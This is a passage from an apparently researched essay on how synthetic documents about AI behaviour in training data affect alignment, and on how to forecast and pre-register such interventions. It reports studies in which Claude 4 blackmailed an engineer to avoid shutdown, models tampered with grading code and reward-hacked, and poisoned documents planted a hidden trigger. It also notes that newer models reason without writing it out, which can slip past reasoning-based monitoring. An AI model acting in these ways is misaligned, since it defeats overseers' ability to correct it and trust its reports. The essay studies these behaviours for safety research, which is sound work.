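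The amount of synthetic text is a weaker explanation. Tice and colleagues' models that received documents late in training saw only about one and a half times as many synthetic tokens as OpenAI's. After post-training, the midtraining version still made bad choices 20 percentage points less often than the model trained without the documents. The lack of other text in OpenAI's mix probably didn't weaken the effect, because Tice and colleagues got their largest effects before post-training from the mix with the highest proportion of synthetic documents. But OpenAI never tried adding documents from the start of pretraining, and says that earlier documents might have more lasting effects.

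### A controlled test of post-training

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* varied the later training more systematically, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. The researchers invented a job, assigning ships to trade routes, that no model could have learned about from the web. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a seven-rule charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All then learned the job from 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

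On new problems where the motives conflicted, the largest model usually followed its documents, obeying the charter 90% of the time after charter documents and choosing profit 92% of the time after profit documents. The researchers then changed 164 of the worked examples, or 2%, to favour the opposite motive. This change outweighed 190 million tokens of documents, reducing obedience to the charter to 13% and profit-seeking to 46%.

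In conversation, though, the model that had mostly abandoned the charter still knew the rules and endorsed them about as often as before.

The method of post-training also mattered. In a separate experiment with a 26-billion-parameter model, charter documents raised obedience by 34 points when the model learned the job from examples, but by 8 points when it learned by reinforcement learning without writing out its reasoning. When it could reason first, the documents had a moderate effect that shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes chose the cheapest ship even after quoting the charter word for word.

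This makes OpenAI's result less surprising but doesn't fully explain it. OpenAI's models did reason before answering, and their reinforcement learning covered mathematics and programming rather than the situations in the documents.

### The case that post-training matters more

Readers of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems turn against people, told the AI Futures Project that publishing such stories might help make them come true. The project's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that text about AI has a minor influence on a finished model compared with post-training. Written when Claude 4 was current, it points out that Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator, and that Claude shares Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most people who write on the internet care less about. It also attributes many of Claude's faults,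 such as flattery, to what developers rewarded.

They expected this influence to grow as developers devoted more compute to reinforcement learning. They thought its share of training compute might rise from 1–10% to half by 2026. They say they know of no formal argument linking a stage's share of compute to its influence on values. The ship experiment supports their conclusion but undermines their reasoning from compute share, since its 164 examples took a tiny share of the compute.

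Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also attributes the faults of current models mainly to post-training. It says that developers' rewards are poorly designed for tasks that are hard to check, and that training models to have good character has not overcome this in practice. OpenAI's goblins also came from a reward.

For direct evidence, the AI Futures Project relies on an Anthropic experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. The researchers had a model write two sets of documents about Claude. In one set (149.9 million tokens), Claude often reward-hacks, and in the other (92.3 million), it never does. The documents discuss the behaviour but contain no demonstrations of it. Training on the first set raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on the second lowered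 it to 3.5%.

Post-training removed the worst effects. Before post-training, a smaller model trained on the first set of documents tried to tamper with the code that graded its answers in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model not trained on them. After any of the realistic kinds of post-training, the rate was zero or close to it. The increase in deception also disappeared, except after one kind of reinforcement learning, when deceptive reasoning still rose from 0.1% to 1.5%. Hu and colleagues tested fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately, and they expect that using both, as companies do, would remove more of the effects.

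Milder effects were harder to remove. Models trained on the first set of documents still reward-hacked slightly more after every kind of post-training, although some of the differences may be noise. In another experiment, models rarely reasoned about how to get a reward after post-training. Hu and colleagues then trained them in a simple setting that rewarded cheating, and the models that had seen the first set of documents developed much more of this reasoning than the others. A developer who tested the models before that last stage would have concluded that the documents no longer had an effect.

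The AI Futures Project is right that ordinary post-training can suppress serious misbehaviour learned from documents, but the experiment does not show that post-training erases everything the model learned from them. The documents were also far more concentrated than a few stories in a web corpus would be.

### The case for intervening in pretraining

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining text when a situation is unlike anything in post-training. The reader agreed that rewards cause flattery but argued that pretraining teaches a model what else a flatterer tends to do, such as encouraging delusions.

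Anthropic found some support for this in Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a test to avoid being shut down. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all the model's training in harmless behaviour was chat without tools, whereas the test gave it tools and let it act. In a related test of sabotage, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further reinforcement learning made the blackmail less common, which counted against the idea that faulty rewards had encouraged it. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude had treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would.

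Another reader worried that a capable model might pretend to accept new values during post-training to protect the values it already had. The AI Futures Project answered that the model would have to be able to pursue goals by the end of pretraining, and that models probably learn to do this later. If models begin to learn this during pretraining, early training would matter more.

Early training also appears harder to undo. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, which found that further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining lasted much better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that pretraining text covers far more situations than post-training can. It proposes attaching first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, to about 10% of pretraining documents, then using post-training to tie the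 resulting character to the assistant.

The two sides partly agree. Alex Turner, who argued in *Self fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that pessimistic text could make models worse, wanted researchers to measure the effect, compare remedies on small models, and then have a company try the best ones at full scale. The AI Futures Project says that if the effect proves important, companies should clean their training data rather than ask everyone to stop writing about AI, and that stories about good AIs should also help in that case. They disagree mainly about how often finished models meet situations that post-training did not prepare them for.

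### Training that carried over to new situations

*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, describes Anthropic's attempts to stop the blackmail and has the best evidence that training can change behaviour in very different situations. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data, then measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in scenarios that gave it a reason to.

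| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI's ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with reasons and more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last dataset, users ask the AI for advice, and the AI itself is not tempted to misbehave. A typical user, who runs security for a power grid, asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test. This result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

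Models trained on the 85-million-token and 3-million-token datasets had indistinguishable test scores, but they differed in a broader audit. The model trained on advice behaved best in the audit, while training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour there. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on cases like the test, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

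Training on a large set of texts about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not mention blackmail. The rate was still falling as the team increased the documents to 350 million tokens. In small Claude models, the benefit survived reinforcement learning and seemed to add to its effect.

OpenAI used about the same number of tokens, so the amount of text alone cannot explain why its documents had so little effect in realistic tests. Anthropic's documents described the model's own character and the reasons behind it in many forms, while OpenAI's were stories about fictional AIs facing situations from a fixed set of questions. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour, while OpenAI followed its documents with training on mathematics and programming. Nobody has tried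 Anthropic's documents with OpenAI's post-training, which would help show how much each difference matters.

Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and saw improvements, but other changes to training make it hard to say how much each method contributed. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack systematic evidence on how the methods work at different model sizes. They also don't expect the methods to stop reward hacking in a model whose training rewards it.

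Seven months later, a colleague was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which some datasets carried over well and others badly. But Anthropic had been applying the successful methods for months by then, so those methods evidently had not solved the problem.

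### Number of documents or share of the corpus

A proxy model trains on much less text than the target model, so a developer adding the same documents to both must decide whether to match the number of documents or their share of the corpus.

The best evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden flaw. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About the same number of planted documents, a few hundred, was enough at every size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the planted documents. But the number also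 stayed about the same when the team halved or doubled the clean text for the two smallest sizes.

Suppose the charity's 10,000 stories produce a useful effect in a proxy trained on 59.3 billion tokens, a hundredth of the Olmo 3 mix. If *k* is the ratio of the two corpus sizes, the number of stories needed for the same effect in the target model can be written as

N_target = N_proxy × *k*^β

where β is 0 if only the number matters and 1 if only the share matters. For a corpus 100 times larger, this gives:

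| What the effect depends on | β | Stories needed | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of documents | 0 | 10,000 | 1 in 706,000 |
| Something in between | 0.5 | 100,000 | 1 in 70,600 |
| Share of the corpus | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 7,060 |

If the stories' effect depends on their share of the training data, the charity's 10,000 stories would be only 1% of the number needed. The AI Futures Project assumes this kind of dilution when it calls anything one person writes "a drop in the ocean". The poisoning result shows that dilution doesn't always protect a model.

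A larger corpus may still protect a model's general character. The phrase in the poisoning experiments appeared nowhere else, so the rest of the corpus contained no examples of how to respond to it. By contrast, the charity's stories would compete with everything else in the corpus about how AIs behave, and a larger corpus contains more of that text. The fact that a few hundred documents can plant a flaw therefore doesn't show that 10,000 stories are enough at any scale. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the flaw in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments.

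A developer can estimate β by trying several doses at two corpus sizes. If an effect takes 2,000 documents in 10 billion tokens and 6,000 in 100 billion, the requirement triples with each tenfold increase in corpus size, so β is about 0.48. Another hundredfold increase would raise the requirement ninefold, to 54,000 documents. That extrapolation could easily be wrong, but a pair of proxy runs that takes less compute can give a range. One proxy model is trained with the planned share of documents and the other with the planned number. If β lies between 0 (only the number matters) and 1 (only the share matters), and nothing else about the target model changes the effect, the first run will underestimate the effect and the second will overestimate it.

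### Which features of a proxy experiment have mattered

The similarity between the test and the training data has mattered most consistently. Effects looked largest on tests that resembled the documents, and in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments those tests were misleading about behaviour elsewhere. It is therefore worth including tasks in which the model has to act, even if the effects are smaller and take more runs to detect. These tests should not depend too heavily on reading the model's reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading the reasoning may catch deception in a proxy but miss it in a newer model.

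The proxy's post-training should also resemble the target's, including any reinforcement learning and any examples that conflict with the documents. In the ship experiment, a developer who left out the 2% of conflicting examples would have predicted the wrong choice most of the time.

Model size seems to matter mainly when the proxy is very small. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, documents had no effect on the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model at doses up to 50 million tokens, but they did change the behaviour of models with 12 billion parameters or more. Hu and colleagues found that documents about reward hacking made larger models reason about rewards more than smaller ones. A failure in a small model is therefore weak evidence that an intervention will fail in a large one.

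The content of the documents matters when a developer hopes to teach more than later training will cover. In one version of the ship experiment, the worked examples followed the charter but used only five of its seven rules. The charter documents raised obedience to the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without examples of dispatchers applying them. The charity's stories have an advantage here because they show an AI admitting its mistakes instead of only stating that it should.

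## Recording predictions before the run and scoring them

A developer can run careful proxy experiments and still fool itself about what they predicted. Suppose it trains proxies of two sizes and runs five tests on each. Some of those ten results will probably agree with the finished target model, and it is easy to remember them as the prediction. Pre-registration prevents this. The developer records a predicted number, the test it refers to and the method of analysis, and dates the record before anyone can know the result. Anyone can then calculate how far the number was too high or too low, whereas a predicted ranking of data recipes only has to get their order right.

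### What a dated record adds

Psychologists took up registration after many of their published findings could not be replicated. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a project that repeated published experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large. Much of the blame fell on flexible analysis, because researchers often made defensible choices, such as which data to exclude or which outcome to report, after seeing the results. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, describes a simulation in which five such choices raised the false positive rate from 5% to over 60%.

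Experiments on language models offer even more choices, and each one costs pennies to try. Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. The test's 2,430 versions differed in the model, system prompt, question and treatment of outliers, among other things. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have found a reasonable-looking version to support almost any conclusion.

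Running several tests of a data intervention raises the chance of a false positive. If documents had no effect on a model, at least one of seven independent tests (the number of chat tests OpenAI ran) would still show a significant difference 30% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. A developer that names its main test in advance keeps the false-positive risk for that test at 5%.

Registration also makes failures visible. A developer that forecasts ten effects and publishes only the three it got right will look reliable unless readers know about the other seven. Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results than other studies, as one would expect if fewer failures go unpublished.

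### Marin's Delphi forecast

The best-known early forecasts of this kind were for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's technical report (2023), the company fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run started, it used this law to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code. It also predicted how many problems GPT-4 would solve in part of a programming benchmark. But OpenAI published these forecasts together with the results, so outsiders could not verify when the forecasts were made or whether others had failed.

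Marin publishes its forecasts before the results are in. Its Delphi suite (2026) began with a recipe, a set of rules that turns any compute budget into a training plan. The learning rate, for example, includes a factor of (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. Marin's *About Delphi* gives T as 628 billion for the largest model, which makes this factor 0.19. A small change in learning rate can alter which dataset looks better, so it helps to fix the rate by rule before anyone sees the result.

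The team then trained small models with compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards. The same budget is enough to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, so the team tried different sizes. One model had 6.7 billion parameters but trained on 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. The largest Delphi model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 25 tokens per parameter.

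The team fitted a curve relating loss to compute using the small models, then extended it to 10²³ FLOPs, about 300 times the compute used for the fit. They registered the forecast before training the large model. Marin reports that the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

A small percentage change in loss can correspond to a large change in compute. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a report by the coding-model company Magic, gives losses for one recipe at 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOPs. The tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 4% on code, 6% on research papers and 9% on mathematical reasoning. At those rates, a 1% error in the loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, and a 0.2% error to misjudging it by 5–12%. The rates would differ somewhat for Delphi, but its forecast was clearly precise.

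The forecasts' precision depended on having small runs of widely different sizes. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about midtraining runs on Delphi models, lets readers leave runs out of the fit. Leaving out the largest of the small runs makes forecasts for the larger models worse, and leaving out more makes the fit fail.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Marin also forecasts scores on MMLU, the programming benchmark HumanEval, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It cannot extrapolate accuracy directly from the models used for the loss forecast, because they were all trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOPs, and Delphi models below that threshold score close to chance.

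The team therefore forecasts the score in two steps. It first uses compute to predict the large model's value on a measure that improves gradually even in small models, such as the probability of each answer to a multiple-choice question. It then converts this value into a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models, some of which answer many questions correctly.

The conversion can magnify errors. In an invented example, let *x* be the average log-probability of the correct answer, and let accuracy on a test with four options be

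accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−5(*x* + 1)))

If the true value of *x* is −0.9 and the forecast is −1.0, the predicted accuracy is 62.5%, while the actual accuracy is 71.7%. Near the top of the curve, where the true value is −0.1 and the forecast is −0.2, the same error makes the predicted accuracy only half a percentage point too low.

The conversion also assumes that a Delphi model with a given *x* gets as many right answers as other developers' models with the same *x*. This resembles the comparability assumption behind the surrogate index, and it could fail if the other models had been trained on multiple-choice questions and Delphi had not. The 0.2% figure applies only to loss.

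### A forecast that the run beat

Marin registered another forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and its training again took about 10²³ FLOPs. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the final loss was lower than the registered 2.252. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that it was within 1% of the forecast, so it was between about 2.23 and 2.252.

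A loss lower than forecast is still a forecast error. Suppose a developer forecasts a loss of 2.252 for its usual data, then adds a new filter and gets 2.235. If its forecasts are usually too high by about 0.017, the filter may have done nothing. To judge the filter, the developer needs to know how far past forecasts missed and in which direction. Praising teams for beating their forecasts makes this harder, because it encourages them to make forecasts that are easy to beat.

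Marin's largest run shows that a forecast can be hard to distinguish from a target. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and trained on 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast, based on runs 300 times smaller, of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well models predict text. Because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run, Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound on performance. Only a score worse than the forecast could count against it. If the score is better, the small runs may have been misleading, or the improvements may have worked.

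*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) records four changes the team made to the run: an update to the data mix, a later switch to another phase of the mix, and two increases in the length of text the model handles at once. These changes make sense given the team's first goal, which was to have the best possible model by December.

Dial also explains that the team wanted an architecture it was confident would scale predictably. Two earlier mixture-of-experts runs had landed within 1% of their targets, and that evidence would not have applied to a very different design. Marin's record therefore shows how well developers can forecast runs they designed to be predictable. A developer trying an unfamiliar intervention should expect larger forecasting errors.

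### One recipe, and only the loss

Delphi's curve would have been wrong for the 129-billion-parameter model, although the two runs used about the same compute. Hall estimates that the newer recipe was, in theory, 6.7 times more efficient, meaning the Delphi recipe would have needed 6.7 times the compute to reach the same loss. Magic says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute.

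The same thing has happened to the industry-wide trend. Using OpenAI's data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of the evaluator METR calculated in November 2026 that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. If a forecaster had extended the old trend in January and expected a fall of 0.01 by autumn, the fall at seven times the rate would have been 0.07, far outside any interval based on the earlier years. A scaling law can still be right about the training recipe it describes, but someone forecasting a model two years away also has to predict what researchers will change by then.

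Changes in training methods are another reason to forecast the difference between a model trained with the altered data and one trained without it. A better optimiser, for example, might lower the loss of both models by similar amounts and leave the difference nearly unchanged. Forecasting the difference doesn't help if the new method changes how strongly models respond to the data, as a change in post-training can.

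Standard confidence intervals for a scaling law assume that the fitted curve has the right shape, which is hard to check beyond the last small run. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (*Conformalized Scaling Laws*) found in a simulation that these intervals contained the true loss less often than they should at larger amounts of compute.

Forecasting loss accurately also doesn't mean that honesty can be forecast accurately. The Delphi models are pretrained only, without instruction or safety training, and loss is unusually regular because it is an average over a huge number of tokens. Behaviour can be much less regular. On one task in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, models had to judge whether a bet was wise without being swayed by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them, so extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction.

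### A registration for a data intervention

Jake Hofman and colleagues designed a short registration form for machine-learning studies. Researchers fill it in twice, as team member Jessica Hullman explains in her blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*. Before training, they record the problem, the variables, how they will build the dataset, the metrics and the baselines. After training but before opening the test data, they add the prediction method and the training details.

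The choice of metric can determine how predictable an outcome appears. Hullman gives the example of sharing on social media. A model can predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post will be shared at least ten times, because very few are, but a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation.

The form suits data interventions. A developer can fill in the first part before it trains any proxies, then add the numerical forecast after the proxies are finished but before it trains the target model. Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents supplies other entries, including exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, and a history of the pilot tests.

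In the invented registration below, a developer takes up the charity's idea and has a model write 600,000 stories in which an AI admits its mistakes.

| Entry | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Corpus snapshot | A midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, frozen on 1 February, with a code that identifies the exact files |
| Dose | 600,000 stories of 840 tokens, used once each: 504 million tokens, or 0.5% of the mix |
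| Target model | 32 billion parameters, with the version numbers of the pretrained weights and the post-training recipe |
| Comparison | The same weights and post-training, with neutral stories in place of the charity's kind |
| Measure | The share of 1,000 programming tasks in which the model makes a mistake and admits it without being asked |
| Judge | The exact version of the grading model, its full prompt, and a rule for refusals and unreadable answers |
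| Pilot history | Proxies of two sizes with three seeds each; 12 grading prompts tried; two other tests dropped, with their results |
| Expected effect | A rise of 15 percentage points, with an 80% interval of 10 to 20 for the measured difference |
| Smallest effect of interest | 5 points |
| Side effect to check | How often the model confesses to mistakes it didn't make |
| Void if | The stories make up less than 0.4% or more than 0.6% of the mix, post-training adds other data about admitting mistakes, or the judge becomes unavailable |

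The number of tasks, 1,000, is based on the smallest effect of interest. Suppose both models admit their mistakes 40% of the time. With 400 tasks for each model, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points, so the real effect could be 5 points even if the measured difference were zero. With 1,000 tasks, the margin is just over 4 points. This margin accounts only for variation from the choice of tasks, so the developer would also have to allow for differences between training runs.

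The prediction should specify the exact version of the judge model, because a company can change a model without changing its name, and a stricter judge would look like a change in the behaviour of the model being tested. A judge with open weights avoids this problem, since the developer can keep a copy. For a forecast of loss, the entry for the measure should name the held-out text.

A developer should void a forecast only under conditions that someone can check without seeing the result. Otherwise it could void the forecasts that turned out wrong. It should also publish the forecasts it voids, because voiding half of them would show that it can't predict its own training plans.

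A registration can state in advance how to handle some changes. Vaccaro suggests rules such as moving to harder questions if a pilot model gets more than 90% right. Here, the developer could register a rule for what to forecast if the final dose is 0.3% instead of 0.5%.

### Scoring an interval

Suppose the two finished models differ by 24 points. The interval of 10 to 20 missed, and the interval score measures how badly:

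score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × *m*

Here *l* and *u* are the ends of the interval, *m* is how far the result lies outside it (0 if the result lies inside), and α is the chance of a miss that the forecaster allowed for. An 80% interval has α = 0.2, so each point outside costs 10. Lower scores are better. The developer's score is

(20 − 10) + 10 × (24 − 20) = 50

A more cautious forecaster who registered 5 to 30 would score 25, the width of that range, because the result lies inside it. If the result had been 15, the developer would have scored 10 and the cautious forecaster still 25. Both would score 25 if the result were 21.5.

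The penalty is set so that forecasters score best by giving their honest opinion. Raising the upper end by one point adds 1 to the width but reduces the penalty by about 10 whenever the result lies above it. This improves the expected score as long as the forecaster thinks such a result has more than a 10% chance. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 10% chance on each side.

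An 80% interval should miss one time in five, so one miss doesn't show that a forecaster is bad. Over 20 independent forecasts, about 16 results should fall inside their intervals. If the intervals are well calibrated, 12 or fewer will fall inside only about 3% of the time, so a count that low would be good evidence of overconfidence.

The scores also need a baseline. The developer could register a second, simple forecast, such as the average effect of its past interventions, and score both. A registered baseline would have shown immediately that the predictions in Manipulating Data Features did little better than always guessing a rise of 10 points.

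### Objections to registration

Maziarz argues that even with perfect registration, researchers can choose a design that will give the result they want, which he calls "pre-hacking". Results often depend on small details of the design, and journals reward novelty. If many teams study the same question, each can register a different design and honestly report a different answer.

Few teams can afford to train a large target model, so a large number of conflicting studies is less likely here. But proxies make another kind of pre-hacking easy. A developer can run 20 tests on its proxies, find the one on which the stories help most, and register only that test. The forecast may then be accurate but still make the stories look more helpful than they are. A pilot history would show the other 19 tests, and the developer could ask someone outside the project to add a test that nobody had tried on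 the proxies.

Vaccaro argues that the low cost of AI experiments lets researchers try many versions and report only one. This is a reply to some researchers who think registration isn't worthwhile because anyone who doubts a result can rerun the experiment. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem, because other people can repeat the version that worked but can't see the ones that failed. Large training runs are also expensive for outsiders to repeat.

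Researchers may also break their own plans. Maziarz cites a finding that in about half of preregistered psychology experiments, researchers did not report all the hypotheses they had registered. Six doctoral students tried Hofman and colleagues' form on a prediction problem. When the team asked what else they would have tried if their test results had been disappointing, half described steps that could have made the results misleading, such as adjusting the model and testing it again, even though they had just heard why registration matters. Hullman calls registration "still an honor system" and warns against treating it as proof of quality. It works better when someone compares the final report with the plan, which takes little time if the plan is as specific as the one above.

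Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. A company may not want competitors to learn its data mix. Publishing the test could also spoil it, because the registration might end up in the target model's training data. The company can instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the registration file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the code if the file includes some random text to prevent guessing. When the company later releases the file, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

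A hash alone doesn't prevent cheating. A company could publish ten hashes, one for a forecast of 0 to 5 points, one for 5 to 10, and so on up to 50, and later release only the file that turned out to be right. The company would do better to deposit one forecast for each intervention with an outside body that opens it on a fixed date, whatever the result.

A harder problem is that the people who make a forecast often control the run as well. If the target model seems likely to miss its forecast, they can add data or adjust the post-training until it doesn't. They may have good reasons to do so, and nobody should leave a model worse just to keep a forecast valid. But they can date and explain every change, as Marin's public records make possible. Before they know the result, they can also test each change on small models and register a revised forecast beside the original. Someone outside the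 training team should then run the final test and score both forecasts.

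## Deciding before and during the large run

A registered forecast helps with a decision only if the developer has also decided which results would make it drop the intervention. The right threshold depends on how often the test is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a developer believes that an intervention is good with probability 0.8, for a gain of 10, and harmful with probability 0.2, for a loss of 100. Going ahead untested has an expected value of

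0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

so the developer should leave the intervention out, although it would probably help.

Now suppose a proxy experiment gives the right verdict 80% of the time, both for good interventions and for harmful ones. A good intervention comes up and passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a harmful one comes up and passes with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the developer goes ahead only after a pass, the expected value is

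0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 2.4

The test is therefore worth 2.4, and the developer should not spend more than that on it, counting any losses from delay. Of the interventions that pass, 0.04 / 0.68 = 5.9% are still harmful. With these stakes, the test must be right more than 71% of the time to be useful.

The 80% decision accuracy of the small models in DataDecide can't go into this formula, because it measures choices between two recipes rather than judgments about a single intervention. A developer could estimate its own error rates from past registered forecasts, though few of those forecasts will cover interventions that failed a test.

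Requiring a second test of the same quality raises the expected value to 4.3 and cuts the harmful share of passes to 1.5%, if the two tests err independently. Two sets of questions put to the same small proxy would probably miss the same harms.

### When the developer can undo the harm

The answer changes if the developer can limit the damage, for example by repeating post-training. The table keeps the same probabilities and varies the loss.

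| Loss if harmful | Value of going ahead untested | Value of going ahead only after a pass | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 100 | −12 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 200 | −32 | −1.6 | 0 |

If the loss is 5, as it might be for a verbal tic, the developer should go ahead even after a failed test, so the test isn't worth running. If the loss is 200, as it might be for a serious flaw in weights that anyone can download, even a passed test isn't enough to justify going ahead. Tests are most useful for losses between these extremes.

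Developers can reverse a harm only if someone notices it. Suppose repeating post-training would cut the loss from 100 to 20, but the developer finds the problem in time in only half of cases. The average loss is then 60, and going ahead without testing has an expected value of −4. In the goblin case, OpenAI started training the next model before it found the cause.

### Committing in stages

A developer can also delay the final decision by saving a checkpoint (a copy of the model partway through training) and training two branches from it, one with the altered data added in midtraining and one without. If the altered branch turns out worse, the developer continues with the other one.

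A comparison branch costs little when the change comes late in training. Olmo 3's midtraining was so short that an extra branch would have cost less than $50,000, not counting post-training. If the change comes at the start of pretraining, a full comparison branch costs as much as a second run.

Storing the checkpoint costs even less. Marin trained its 8-billion-parameter model with an optimiser that keeps two extra numbers for each weight, so at four bytes per number a full checkpoint takes about 96 gigabytes. But the project kept permanent checkpoints only every 20,000 steps, and the gap between them grew from 84 billion tokens to 336 billion as the project increased the amount of text per step. A developer should therefore save an extra checkpoint just before introducing a change.

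A late trial can be misleading about an early intervention, as Tice and colleagues showed with early and late negative documents. It also can't properly test a pretraining filter, because the model has already trained on the text the filter would remove.

The learning rate also affects a trial's results. After the 8B model's first cooldown, a stage in which the learning rate falls, Marin trained short side branches at the low final rate. Adding synthetic mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 50.9% to 61.1%, but only from 18.4% to 21.1% on a harder test. Adding FLAN left the MMLU score almost unchanged, although FLAN had helped in earlier trials that began from a model still training at a high rate. A disappointing result at a low learning rate is therefore weak evidence against using the same data earlier.

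### Short annealing runs

Those earlier trials were annealing runs, which test a data source on a model that is mostly trained. A high learning rate makes the model's weights fluctuate, which hides some of what it has learned. Annealing lowers the rate over a short run so that the weights settle. Marin typically mixed 70% ordinary pretraining text with 30% from the source under test, and compared the result with a run on ordinary text alone.

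The best mix was 70% ordinary text, 15% FLAN and 15% from a high-quality source. Using FLAN for the full 30% did worse than using only ordinary text. Combining all the high-quality sources did about as well as the average of the separate trials, so variety brought no benefit. A developer who tested each source alone would have missed the value of combining FLAN with another source.

The Marin team did not fully follow these results. It left FLAN out of the first real cooldown because it distrusted FLAN's repetitive templates, and left out synthetic mathematics for a similar reason. The team later called leaving out the mathematics a mistake, and it included both in the final cooldown.

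### Testing checkpoints during the run

Annealing also shows a run's progress more clearly. Early in the 8B run, Marin lowered the learning rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000, measured the model, and raised the rate again. It later changed this to 2,000 steps in every 20,000, and loss fell more clearly on text like the training data.

However, loss rose on text from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. The team found that some of the test texts ended in a space, unlike the training texts, and that annealing had made the model more confident that no space would come. Someone looking only at the charts might have concluded that the model was getting worse at informal writing. A developer should look at the individual texts behind a bad measurement before stopping a run over it.

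Testing many checkpoints raises the risk of a false alarm, as does running many different tests, so it makes sense to confirm an alarm on a later checkpoint. To test for honesty and similar behaviours, the developer would also have to give each checkpoint some post-training.

### Predicting the end of a loss curve

A developer can also extrapolate the loss of a run in progress. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* does this for midtraining runs on mathematical text. If τ is the fraction of the run completed, the predicted loss is

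L(τ) = F + A × g(τ)

where F is the final loss, A sets the size of the remaining drop, and g is a curve that reaches 0 at the end. The page compares several shapes for g. One is exponential:

g(τ) = (e^(−rτ) − e^(−r)) / (1 − e^(−r))

A larger r means more of the drop comes early. The method fits F, A and r to the points so far, then compares F with the loss at the end.

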